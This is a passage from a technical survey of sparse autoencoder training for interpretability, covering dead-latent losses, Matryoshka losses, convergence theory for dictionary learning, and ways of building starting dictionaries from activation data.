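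The new term improved readouts but did not make the latents clearer. In a single pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new term across 60 families of concepts. GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text stayed a little closer to the originals, but its accuracy at choosing the right person's name to complete a sentence fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

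### Terms against dead latents

The reconstruction loss can't improve a dead latent, so the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues gives such latents a task of their own. At each step, it takes the error that the active latents leave, e = x − x̂, and has the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, predict that error:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \|e-\hat e\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = \|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

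Here ê is the sum of those latents' atoms, each multiplied by its latent's value, and α is usually 1/32. Dead latents thus move towards whatever the SAE still reproduces badly. The term requires about 10% more computation. Gao and colleagues report that it leaves almost no latents dead by the end of training, although their largest SAE still had some.

Anthropic's interpretability team uses a simpler term for JumpReLU SAEs, which Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe:

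$$L_P = \lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - a_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

In this formula θ_i is the latent's threshold, d_i is its atom, and a_i is its value before the threshold rule. (The published formula uses the value after the rule, but the team calls the term "pre-act loss", which implies the value before.) The term is zero when the latent fires. Otherwise, the gradient raises a_i by the same small amount however far it is from the threshold. Most latents don't fire on most inputs, so the term applies almost all the time and its weight λ_P is tiny, at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

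Unlike the auxiliary loss, this penalty carries no information about what the SAE fails to reconstruct. It gets a silent latent firing by raising its bias and turning its encoder direction towards the average activation. The reconstruction loss must then train the latent to represent something useful. In notes they present as informal, Conerly and colleagues call the penalty "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" but give no figures.

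### The nested Matryoshka loss

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write the nested loss as a sum over several dictionary sizes m, each using only the first m latents:

$$L = \sum_{m}\Big\|x-\Big(b+\sum_{j\le m} z_j d_j\Big)\Big\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

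Suppose again that A and B are orthogonal features, that A is present whenever B is, and that the nested dictionaries have 1 and 2 latents. The true dictionary, A and B, and the absorbed dictionary, A and (A + B)/√2, both reconstruct the input A + B exactly when both latents are available. With only the first latent, the true dictionary still reconstructs A, leaving a squared error of 1. The absorbed dictionary's first latent is inactive on this input, so its squared error is 2. The nested loss is therefore lower for the true dictionary, even though plain squared error is the same for both.

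The smallest level is too narrow a dictionary, so the nested loss removes some absorption but adds some hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a formal argument that the smallest level learns the general feature, but the argument needs an extra assumption about centring, symmetry or how optimisation proceeds.

Bussmann and colleagues found that in a toy model whose features formed a tree, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" as ordinary SAEs grew from 300 to 1,000 latents and "Lily" gained its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other types but explained slightly less of the variance.

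*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes its SAEBench results as best or near best on sparse probing and on removing chosen concepts, though the method uses more computation. Results on synthetic data were less consistent.

### What a better start could repair

The starting weights can determine which of several equally good dictionaries an SAE learns, and they can ensure that latents fire early enough to receive a gradient. But gradient descent will move the weights away from even a good starting point if a small change lowers the loss.

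Dead latents are therefore the easiest fault to fix with better starting weights. Gao and colleagues credit most of their improvement to the auxiliary loss together with the copied encoder, which is a choice of starting weights. Conerly and colleagues use a sample of activations to set the encoder biases so that every latent initially fires at a chosen rate, and they consider this important too. Unlike starting weights, which are set only once, an added loss term can revive latents that die later in training.

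The choice of starting weights can also reduce disagreement between runs when the loss has many equally good solutions. One atom can reproduce the dominant direction found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Several atoms can also reproduce it together if each points partly along it and their other components cancel. Nothing in TopK training favors one of these solutions over another, so each run finds a different set of atoms. As a result, only 5.5% of the 50 latents with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions had a close match in another run. Starting one atom along the dominant direction raised this to 68%, but the error outside that direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

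A small L1 penalty on top of TopK worked better. Partly aligned atoms need larger values than a single aligned atom to produce the same output, so the penalty favours the aligned one. In a separate set of runs, the penalty raised the share of matched latents from 6% to 95% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. This is evidence of greater stability, but it doesn't show that the matched latents are easier to interpret.

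The choice of starting weights can't change how much each direction contributes to the loss. An atom for the direction with variance 1 still reduces the error by only a hundredth as much as an atom for the direction with variance 100. Starting with atoms copied from activations may even add to the imbalance, since activations lean towards high-variance directions. The copied atoms also contain no information about which directions the later layers use. End-to-end training gets that information by running those layers.

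Absorption is the clearest case in which the loss has to change. Chanin and colleagues prove that any degree of absorption δ, from 0 to 1, allows perfect reconstruction. Let the first latent have encoder direction A − δB and atom A, and let the second have encoder direction B and atom B + δA. On the input A + B they take the values 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)A + (B + δA) = A + B

Training on squared error alone would leave a correct starting dictionary (δ = 0) unchanged. With an L1 penalty that multiplies each value by its atom's length, the penalty on this input is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ grows from 0 to 1, so training moves towards absorption even from a correct start. TopK creates a similar pressure when k is too small for the number of features present.

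Starting the atoms from data points is unlikely to prevent absorption completely. Because feature A is present whenever feature B is, an atom copied from an activation containing B points along A + B, which is the absorbed direction. Stevens's practitioner's guide, *Training SAEs*, recommends using the Matryoshka loss as well as starting the atoms from data points.

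## Why the starting dictionary can decide what is learned

Gradient descent changes an SAE's weights in small steps that each lower the loss a little. It can stop at a dictionary that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists, so the dictionary the SAE learns depends partly on its starting weights.

### Many minima

Reordering an SAE's latents, each with its encoder direction and atom, leaves the output unchanged, so any dictionary of n atoms has n! equally good versions. These copies are harmless, but they mean that the loss can't be convex. If one SAE has atoms A and B and another has them in the opposite order, averaging their weights gives an SAE with two atoms along A + B, which usually reconstructs worse than either.

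Some minima are worse than the best one. Suppose each input contains exactly one of three equally common features A, B and C, at strength 1. A is orthogonal to the other two, while B and C have a cosine of 0.5. The SAE has three latents, k = 1, and encoder directions equal to its atoms. If the atoms are A, B and C, the error is zero. If instead two atoms point along A and one points halfway between B and C, the error is still zero on A but 0.25 on B and C, which averages to about 0.17. The halfway atom has a cosine of about 0.87 with B, so an atom at A would need a higher cosine than that to be selected on inputs that contain B. Its cosine with B is 0, so no small change helps, and the two atoms stay at A. The auxiliary loss for dead latents doesn't help either if both of them still fire on some inputs.

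*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the loss more generally, using an approximation and assuming that activations are sums of feature directions. As long as the set of latents that fire on each input doesn't change, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, but not in both together. The paper proves that spurious "partial minima" are widespread, where changing neither the encoder alone nor the decoder alone lowers the loss, although a better SAE exists. Their latents are polysemantic, and absorption is one example. Training may escape some partial minima by changing both parts at once, so the theorem doesn't show how often it gets stuck.

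Archetypal analysis, a related method with the same two-part structure, describes each data point as a weighted average of a few extreme points, or archetypes. In *Archetypal Analysis++*, Mair and Sjölund (2023) choose the starting archetypes from the data one at a time, favouring points that the archetypes chosen so far reproduce badly. On 15 real datasets, this start almost always beat the alternatives, including points drawn uniformly at random. Uniform sampling can pick redundant points, much like the two atoms at A.

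### One gradient step

For half the squared error, with e = x − x̂ as the part of the input that the SAE failed to reproduce, a gradient step of size η changes a firing latent's atom d_j and encoder direction w_j as follows:

$$d_j \leftarrow d_j + \eta\, z_j\, e, \qquad w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(d_j\cdot e)\,x$$

A latent that doesn't fire has z_j = 0 and stays where it is.

Take the input x = (1, 0), the atoms d₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₂ = (0.6, −0.8), encoder directions equal to the atoms, no biases, and k = 1. The dot products with x are 0.8 and 0.6, so latent 1 wins. The copy is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48), which leaves e = (0.36, −0.48). With η = 0.5, the atom moves to

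(0.8, 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.36, −0.48) = (0.944, 0.408)

Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.918, 0.397). The atom's cosine with x has risen from 0.8 to 0.918, while latent 2 hasn't moved.

The encoder direction of latent 1 also stays the same in this step, because 0.8 was already the best strength for the old atom. When x comes up again, the best strength for the new atom is 0.918, so the encoder direction moves towards x as well. Latent 1 is then selected for x by a wider margin. If latent 2 had started slightly closer to x than latent 1, it would have received these updates instead.

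With a larger k, several latents fire and all move towards the same leftover e, in proportion to their values. Latents in a ReLU encoder don't compete in this way, but *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a latent gets no gradient from an input on which its value before the ReLU is negative. Some dead latents have a geometric cause visible before training, according to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

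### What a near start guarantees

Once the right latents fire, the same mechanism pulls each atom towards its feature. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, turned this into a proof. Their data are sums of G unknown feature directions in d dimensions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i f_i + \text{noise}$$

The proof needs several assumptions:

- At most k features are present in an input. All features are about equally common, with a probability of order k/G, and any two occur together with a probability of order k²/G², roughly as if they were independent.
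- The strength c_i of a feature that is present averages zero and has variance 1. Strengths are pairwise independent, extreme values are rare, and no strength is closer to zero than some constant C ≤ 1.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent across coordinates, and small.
- Feature directions have length 1, and the dot product of any two is at most μ/√d in size. The features also don't crowd into one part of the space. Formally, the matrix of all feature directions stretches no vector by more than order √(G/d).
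- G is at most a constant multiple of d, and k is at most a small constant times √d/(μ log d).
- Every step uses a fresh batch of roughly Gk samples, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm needs a starting dictionary in which each atom is within a distance δ of its own feature, where δ is a small constant divided by log d. The order and signs of the atoms don't matter. The difference between the starting and true dictionaries must also have a spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector) no more than twice that of the true dictionary.

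Each step first computes the dot product of the input with every atom and sets those smaller than C/2 to zero. If the atoms are close enough, this almost always finds exactly the features that are present, with the right signs. The dot product with the correct atom is nearly c_i, while the contributions of other features mostly cancel. The algorithm then adds to each atom the average leftover, multiplied by the sign of the atom's coefficient. The expected change is

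$$\eta\, r_i\,(f_i - \lambda_i d_i - \varepsilon_i)$$

where r_i is the feature's frequency times its average absolute strength, λ_i is the cosine between atom and feature, and ε_i is an error of order k/d. Since λ_i is close to 1, the atom moves almost straight towards its feature. After s steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d_i^{(s)}-f_i\|^2 \le (1-\tau)^s\,\|d_i^{(0)}-f_i\|^2 + O(k/d)$$

for some τ between 0 and 1/2. The squared distance shrinks by a constant fraction per step until it reaches a floor of order k/d. A more complicated update makes the floor negligible.

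Arora and colleagues explain why the algorithm can succeed here even though the problem is non-convex. If the true strengths were given, the squared error would be a convex function of the dictionary with a single minimum. The algorithm doesn't have the true strengths, but when it has the right features and signs, its steps point in nearly the same direction as steps that would minimise that function.

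To find a starting dictionary close to the true features, the method picks two samples u and v and averages the matrix xxᵀ over many fresh samples x, giving each the weight (x · u)(x · v). Suppose u and v have exactly one feature in common. Whenever x contains that feature, the feature contributes c_i² times a fixed number to the weight, so its contributions always have the same sign and add up. The contributions of features found only in u or only in v mostly cancel. The main direction (top singular vector) of the averaged matrix is then close to the shared feature.

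The algorithm keeps this direction if it is much stronger than the second-strongest one and isn't close to a direction already on the list. It repeats this with new pairs until it has G directions. With high probability, these are close enough for the convergence theorem to apply, though this part of the proof requires the features to overlap even less.

The required closeness is strict. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 1/log d is about 0.15 with natural logarithms, and two unit vectors that far apart have a cosine of 0.99. The closest random atom has a cosine of only about 0.15. The limit on k is also tight. If μ and the unknown constant are both set to 1, it allows about four features per input, while the Qwen team's SAEs use 50 or 100 latents.

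### The matching result for autoencoders

*On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2019) extends the theory to gradient descent on an autoencoder's squared error. The autoencoder uses the same weights for encoder and decoder, has no decoder bias, and has its atoms rescaled to length 1 after every step. The starting dictionary must be as close to the true one as Arora and colleagues require. The distance between them then again shrinks by a constant fraction per step until it reaches a small floor. The proof assumes unlimited data and adds the condition that three given features occur together with a probability of order k³/G³.

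The case closest to an SAE has a ReLU encoder and features whose strengths are all positive and lie between two fixed bounds. The encoder biases must be negative enough to keep latents at zero when their features are absent. But a negative bias also makes the remaining values too small, which introduces an error into the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues found no constant bias that avoids both problems, so their proof shrinks the biases towards zero as the atoms improve. The proof also limits k to order log² d, which they call "rather restrictive".

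They describe the validity of a random start as an open problem, and a small experiment shows why. They drew 10,000 points from ten noisy clusters in 784 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with ten latents from three starts: the true cluster centres plus noise, the top ten principal components, and random numbers. When the data had little noise, all three starts led to low reconstruction error, but only the start near the true centres recovered them.

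The result shows clearly that low error does not guarantee a correct dictionary, but it probably overstates the risk for a modern SAE. The experiment halved the encoder biases at every step, so little kept the code sparse after the first ten of its 50 steps. When ten latents can fire together, they can reproduce ten clusters even if none of the latents matches a cluster. TopK with a small k would have allowed fewer such solutions.

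### Random patches as a dictionary

Neither theorem covers the simplest way to start from data, which is to use whole data points as atoms. Arora and colleagues remark that random numbers and samples "often work" as starting points, but say they don't know how to analyse them. A data point doesn't in general meet their condition. If it contains k nearly orthogonal features of equal strength, its cosine with each of them is about 1/√k, or 0.14 for k = 50.

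Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, had already tested such dictionaries without training them at all. They cut whitened patches of 6 by 6 pixels from colour images, which gave vectors of 108 numbers, and built dictionaries of 1,600 atoms in several ways. They then combined every dictionary with several encoders and trained a linear classifier on the resulting codes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the cross-validated accuracies in per cent included these:

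| Source of the dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold | Single best atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0 | 73.2 | 65.8 |
| Random patches | 76.6 | 78.1 | 70.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5 | 76.7 | 68.8 |
| Sparse coding | 78.5 | 78.5 | 70.8 |
| Matching pursuit, 10 atoms per patch | 79.0 | 79.4 | 70.7 |

The sparse coding encoder solves a small optimisation problem for every patch. The soft threshold only takes dot products with the atoms and subtracts a constant, which makes it similar to a ReLU encoder with copied weights and a fixed bias. (It also keeps strong negative responses, as separate outputs.)

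Replacing the single-atom encoder with the soft threshold raised accuracy by 8 points when the dictionary was random patches. Replacing the patches with the best learned dictionary raised it by only 1.3 points when the encoder was the soft threshold. On the separate test images, random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1%, compared with 78.8% when sparse coding was used both to learn the dictionary and to encode. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, random patches reached 95.0% with the sparse coding encoder, and a learned dictionary reached 94.1% with the same encoder.

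Coates and Ng conclude that the choice of encoder matters more than the exact atoms, provided the atoms roughly cover the data. Taking the atoms from data still helped on CIFAR-10, where patches did clearly better than random numbers. The results fit this conclusion less well on Caltech 101, which had only 30 labelled images per class. With the soft threshold, patches reached 64.3% there, below both random numbers (66.6%) and learned sparse coding (67.7%). Coates and Ng expect learning to matter more when the dictionary is small.

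These accuracies measure how useful the whole code is. The CIFAR-10 classifier combined 12,800 numbers per image, so it could succeed even if no single atom represented anything we could name. The study is good evidence that sampled data can replace a learned dictionary for classification, but it doesn't establish that the sampled atoms are interpretable.

### Whether the data determine one dictionary

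A start can be "near the truth" only if there is a single true dictionary, and there may not be one even with unlimited data. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which an observation takes only the values u and v, each half of the time. In one model, two concepts are equally common, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. In another model, concept a is present in three quarters of cases and concept b in the rest. Concept a produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while b always produces v. Both models fit the data perfectly, but an observed v identifies the concept with certainty in the first model and is equally likely to come from a or b in the second.

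Their general theorem applies to a broad class of such models. Under this theorem, the data determine the concepts if reordering them is the only transformation compatible with both the concepts' assumed distribution and the assumed way they produce activations. Otherwise, an SAE could fit the data equally well with different latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive strong conditions under which a dictionary is unique. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most K features with non-negative strengths. No combination of up to 2K feature directions may nearly cancel out. Every set of K features must occur together, with enough variety in their strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same kind and size can describe the activations exactly using at most K atoms per input. No dictionary of any size can do so with fewer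 than K atoms per input, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K atoms for at least one input.

An SAE with the right number of latents and the right k has only one best dictionary, so the starting dictionary no longer decides which of several equally good solutions it learns. But local minima remain. In the three-feature example, gradient descent can still miss the best dictionary even though it is unique.

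### How real activations differ

The theorems require features to occur together about as often as they would if they were independent. A feature that implies another, its parent, violates this condition. If 50 of 32,768 features are present on average, a feature of average frequency occurs with its parent about 650 times more often than it would with an independent feature of average frequency. The uniqueness condition also fails, because the more specific feature never occurs without its parent.

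Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for such hierarchies, which guarantees latents that fire at the right times but not atoms that point in the right directions. For a general feature f_P and a specific feature f_C that implies it, any λ ≥ 0 gives

$$c_P f_P + c_C f_C = (c_P+\lambda c_C)\,f_P + c_C\,(f_C-\lambda f_P)$$

Both sides use two latents, which fire on exactly the same inputs, so squared error can't determine λ. The starting weights may influence it instead. A negative λ would give absorption, but the theorem excludes it by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, in which case the latent for the general feature would need a negative value on some inputs. Nobody knows how well that assumption fits a real network.

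Frequencies also differ far more than the theory allows. In the update of Arora and colleagues, an atom moves at a speed proportional to its feature's frequency. With the long-tailed frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the atom for the most common feature would move about 20,000 times as fast as the atom for the rarest. Sampling data points for the starting dictionary also tends to miss rare features. A feature that occurs in one input in 316,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 32,768 sampled activations.

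The true number of features is also unknown, and it is probably larger than the dictionary. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers the most common features. Specifically, it recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features that don't fit in the dictionary. They assume that k matches the true number of features per input, and they don't show that training from any particular start reaches such a dictionary.

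To test the theory, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their atoms, while principal components shared at most 15%. This agreement is considerable, but some of it could come from properties common to all TopK SAEs.

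Latents for general features also detected those features better than earlier work on absorption suggests. For words starting with "a", the best latent got worse at detecting them as the SAEs grew, then improved again in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs used the same k as the largest, so too small a k was probably the main cause.

In all of these theorems, a feature is a single direction. A curved concept, such as the circle of weekdays, has no true set of atoms for the starting dictionary to be near, and the atoms' starting angle can determine where they end up.

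## Building the starting dictionary from data

The convergence proofs require starting atoms much closer to the true features than random vectors are, and a sample of activations is the obvious place to look for better ones. Dictionary learning used this idea long before SAEs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016), for example, recommends starting from randomly chosen training samples to shorten learning. SAE researchers have often used random atoms anyway. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) still draws every atom at random and copies it into the encoder.

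### Datapoint initialisation

The best-known recipe for SAEs comes from Anthropic. Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Point Initialization for Dictionary Models*, describe it in five steps:

1. Draw as many activations at random as the SAE has latents.
2. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from each one.
3. Mix each centred activation with a random vector r.
4. Use the mixed vectors as the encoder directions.
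5. Copy the transpose of the encoder into the decoder, so that every atom equals its encoder direction.

The mixing rule is

$$w = p\,(x-\mu) + (1-p)\,r$$

where r comes from Kaiming initialisation, a standard rule for drawing random weights. With p = 1 the start is pure data, and with p = 0 it is an ordinary random start. Bhargava and colleagues used p = 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for weakly causal crosscoders, which are relatives of the SAE that cover several layers at once. Nine months earlier, Anthropic's setup was different. Conerly and colleagues drew the atoms at random, copied a scaled-down version into the encoder, and took only the encoder biases from data.

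A larger p keeps the mixture closer to the activation. For example, a centred activation of (0.6, 0.8) and a random vector of (−0.8, 0.6) both have length 1. With p = 0.8, their mixture is (0.32, 0.76), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the activation. With p = 0.4, the mixture is (−0.24, 0.68), and the cosine falls to 0.55. These two vectors are at right angles, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any activation, so the cosines there are about the same.

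However, they apply only if both vectors are about equally long. Conerly and colleagues scale activations to an average length of √d, which is 48 in Gemma-2-2B, while a Kaiming vector in its usual form has a length of about 1.4. If the centred activation is 30 times as long as r, the cosine exceeds 0.99 even with p = 0.4, so the noise hardly matters. The five steps don't rescale the vectors before mixing them, so the same p could add a lot of noise in one implementation and almost none in another.

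Bhargava and colleagues give no rule for choosing p. Stevens, whose guide includes their two values, infers from the difference that no single p suits every case. It would make sense to scale the activations and the random vectors to the same length, then try several values of p.

The mixed vectors also need rescaling to length 1 before training starts. If a latent's encoder direction and atom both equal w, it responds to the input w with a value of |w|², so its output has length |w|³. This matches the input's length only when w has length 1; if w has length 2, the output has length 8.

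### Why it might help

Bhargava and colleagues' intuition is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and starting from data puts the weights where activations are dense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes how a bad start can put latents in regions with few activations, where the gradient is weak, and this is one cause of dead latents. OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization*, a page of software documentation, explains that latents compete, and starting from data gives each one a patch of inputs on which it "wins", so it gets some gradient.

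With p = 1 and all atoms rescaled to length 1, every latent has at least one such input. An atom has a cosine of 1 with the activation it came from, so its latent has the largest value of any latent on that activation. If k is 1, the SAE reconstructs this activation perfectly before training. If k is larger, other latents fire as well, and the reconstruction is usually too long.

In Anthropic's largest SAE, with 524,000 latents, datapoint initialisation lowered L0 by about 17% and squared error by about 4%. The reductions were smaller for crosscoders, about 1% and 2.3%. The activations came from a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been through pretraining, and Bhargava and colleagues report consistent results on other models. They also tried variations, such as sampling the activations in stages, but none was consistently better than the basic method.

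A lower L0 normally raises the error, so it is encouraging that both fell, but this doesn't establish that the latents match features better. Absorption also lowers L0 without raising the error, and starting from data may make it more likely, so absorption could account for some of the improvement. The note reports no measurements of absorption, dead latents or interpretability, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

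### How close a data point is to its features

An atom copied from a centred activation with k orthogonal, equally strong features has a cosine of only 1/√k with each of them, because at strength 1 the activation has length √k and a dot product of 1 with each feature. The cosine is 0.71 for two features and 0.22 for 20. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values between 80 and 320. If those values match the true number of features per input, the cosine is between 0.11 and 0.06. The closest of 73,728 random atoms would have a cosine of about 0.09 with any given feature. By this calculation, an atom copied from an activation with 160 equally strong features is no closer to any of them than the best random atom is.

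The assumption of equal strengths probably makes this look worse than it is. If one feature is five times as strong as each of the others, its cosine with the activation is 0.75 when there are 20 features and 0.37 when there are 160. A dictionary of data points therefore starts reasonably close to features that are sometimes very strong. Squared error already favours those features, so this start helps least with the features an SAE is most likely to miss.

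A new latent responds most strongly to inputs that share many features with the original activation. Two activations that share j of their k features have a cosine of j/k, so with k = 20, sharing one feature gives a cosine of only 0.05, while sharing ten gives 0.5. Training then has to separate the original activation's features. It can do so partly because gradient steps average over many inputs, so features common to those inputs add up while the rest mostly cancel. But if the 20 features are equally strong, nothing in the atom determines which of them it will move towards, and several atoms may end up at the same common feature.

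### Peigné's toy experiments

Pierre Peigné tested starting weights built from data two years before Anthropic's note, which acknowledges the earlier work. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023), a project supervised by Lee Sharkey, aimed to reduce the computation needed for training. Peigné compressed 256, 512 or 1,024 synthetic features into 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and as many latents as features.

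The experiment compared four starting dictionaries. The first two, Xavier and orthogonal initialisation, used no data. Xavier initialisation draws independent random numbers, while orthogonal initialisation spreads the atoms evenly over the dimensions (256 atoms can't all be at right angles in 128 dimensions). The third came from a singular value decomposition of a sample of the data, and the fourth used the sampled data points themselves as atoms. Training stopped when MMCS reached 0.99 or after a fixed number of steps (140 for the two smaller problems and 400 for the largest).

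When the dictionary started from raw data points, MMCS was above 0.60 immediately, compared with less than 0.30 for the orthogonal start. A single data point with a cosine that high to one of its features would contain only two or three equally strong features. Peigné's inputs may have had more, because MMCS counts only the best match for each feature, which often comes from an input with unusually few features or one in which that feature is strong.

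The raw-data start lost its early lead as MMCS rose. On average, it reached 0.95 sooner with 256 and 1,024 features, but the orthogonal start reached it sooner with 512. Beyond 0.95, the orthogonal start was always faster. Peigné suspected that the last few hundredths depended on rare features that were either missing from the sample or hidden behind common ones.

To test this, Peigné replaced between 0.1% and 20% of the starting atoms with vectors meant to contain rare features, and tried three ways of finding them:

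- subtracting the average of a batch from a randomly chosen data point
- grouping the data into clusters and subtracting a cluster's centre from one of its members
- using an outlier detector to pick data points that were unlike their neighbours

With 512 features, the cluster and outlier methods always reached 0.99 sooner than raw data, and subtracting the batch average did so when it supplied between 0.5% and 10% of the atoms. The results were less consistent with 256 features, where the cluster method beat raw data when it supplied 5, 10 or 20% of the atoms, but not 15%. The largest speed-up over the orthogonal start was about 10%, from the cluster method at 5%. The outlier method also beat the orthogonal start at 10% and 20%, but not at 15%.

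Nothing obvious explains why 15% should fail when 10% and 20% succeed, so much of this variation may be noise. Peigné calls the results "a bit weird and not very conclusive" and points out that they cover only two of the three problem sizes, a few settings and no real activations. The immediate rise in MMCS is more convincing, since it follows from the fact that the data contain the features. The 10% speed-up is weak evidence for any particular way of collecting rare features.

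Readers of the post were more interested in using data points to restart dead latents during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar method in Anthropic's 2023 work, which periodically reinitialised dead latents from examples that the SAE reconstructed badly. One commenter worried that restarting many latents at once could give several of them the same feature, and suggested clustering the badly reconstructed examples first. Peigné preferred to extract the rare features from such examples instead of using the worst examples directly.

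### Averages and k-means centroids

If several activations share a feature, averaging them makes that feature stand out. Take s activations that all contain feature f at strength 1, each along with k − 1 other features. Suppose that all the features are orthogonal and equally strong, and that none of the others occurs twice. The average contains f at full strength and each of the s(k − 1) other features at strength 1/s. Together these other features have a squared length of (k − 1)/s, so the cosine between the average and f is

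$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)/s}}$$

For s = 1 this is 1/√k, as before. When k = 20, it rises from 0.22 for a single activation to 0.92 for s = 100. Reaching 0.9 takes about 81 activations when k is 20 and about 680 when k is 160.

In a real sample, other features will occur more than once. Those that are as common in the group as elsewhere do little harm, because subtracting the overall mean removes their average contribution. Features that are more common in the group than elsewhere pull the average away from f. If half of the activations that contain f also contain a second feature g, which is otherwise rare, the average approaches f + g/2, and its cosine with f is at most 0.89, however many activations are averaged. If g always accompanies f, the average points along f + g and the limit is 0.71. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the absorbed direction that a single data point would give.

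The larger difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which activations share a feature. K-means clustering is one way to look for groups that do. It assigns each activation to the nearest of several centroids, moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats. A centroid comes close to a feature, as in the formula, if the activations in its cluster share that feature and little else.

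K-means will rarely form such clusters around weak features. Two activations with 20 equally strong, orthogonal features are a squared distance of 40 apart if they share none of them and 38 apart if they share one, so sharing one feature barely brings them closer. If one feature is five times as strong as the others, two activations that share only this feature are still 38 apart, but two that share no features are 64 apart when one of them has it. So k-means groups activations by their strongest features, or by sets of features that tend to occur together.

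K-means puts each activation into only one cluster, whereas an SAE describes it with several atoms. *SplInterp* (2025) treats SAEs as a bridge between k-means and principal component analysis. A TopK SAE is closest to k-means when k = 1, because a single atom has to represent the whole input. As k grows, there is less reason to expect good centroids to be good atoms.

### Three starts for a mixture model

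Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, compared data points, k-means centroids and random numbers as starts for a mixture of factor analysers. This isn't an SAE. It divides the space of activations into regions, each with a centroid and a few directions of variation around it, and describes an activation by its region and its position within that region. Shafran and colleagues changed only the starting centroids and trained until the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data, had almost stopped changing:

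| Starting centroids | Training steps | Average distance between final centroids | Standard deviation of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data points | 26,136 | 143.8 | 106.2 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.3 | 65.4 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 71.9 | 10.3 |

Starting from data points took a third fewer steps than starting from random numbers. Random numbers also often led to poor solutions. Starting from K-means took slightly more steps than starting from data points, and the clustering took extra time, but the final model fitted the data better and its centroids covered the data more evenly. Shafran and colleagues conclude that starting from data points is more prone to local minima. They suggest replacing starting points that lie too close together, which would also be easy to try with an SAE.

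For their main models, they ran k-means on 4 million activations with up to about 32,000 centroids. With the most centroids, that is about 125 activations per centroid. Under the assumptions of the averaging formula, this is enough for a cosine above 0.9 if k is 20, but not if k is 160.

A good centroid for this kind of mixture model may still be a poor atom, because the mixture model uses a centroid as a location, while an SAE adds a multiple of an atom to its output. Shafran and colleagues tested both uses by trying to steer Gemma-2-2B's output towards a concept at layer 18. Moving activations part of the way towards a centroid scored 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, while adding a multiple of the centroid scored 0.12. Some of this gap may arise because their centroids include the overall mean, which would be subtracted before using them as an SAE's starting atoms.

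### Singular vectors

A singular value decomposition of centred activations gives their principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a layer can't have more principal components than dimensions, but may have many more features than dimensions if it is in superposition. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so principal components could supply only about 2% of a dictionary with 32,768 atoms.

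Principal components are also likely to be the wrong directions, because they are always orthogonal and features in superposition can't all be. In the earlier example with red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other, suppose the three colours occur independently and are equally common and equally strong. The activations then vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so any two axes at right angles are equally valid principal components, and the decomposition contains no information about the directions of the three colours.

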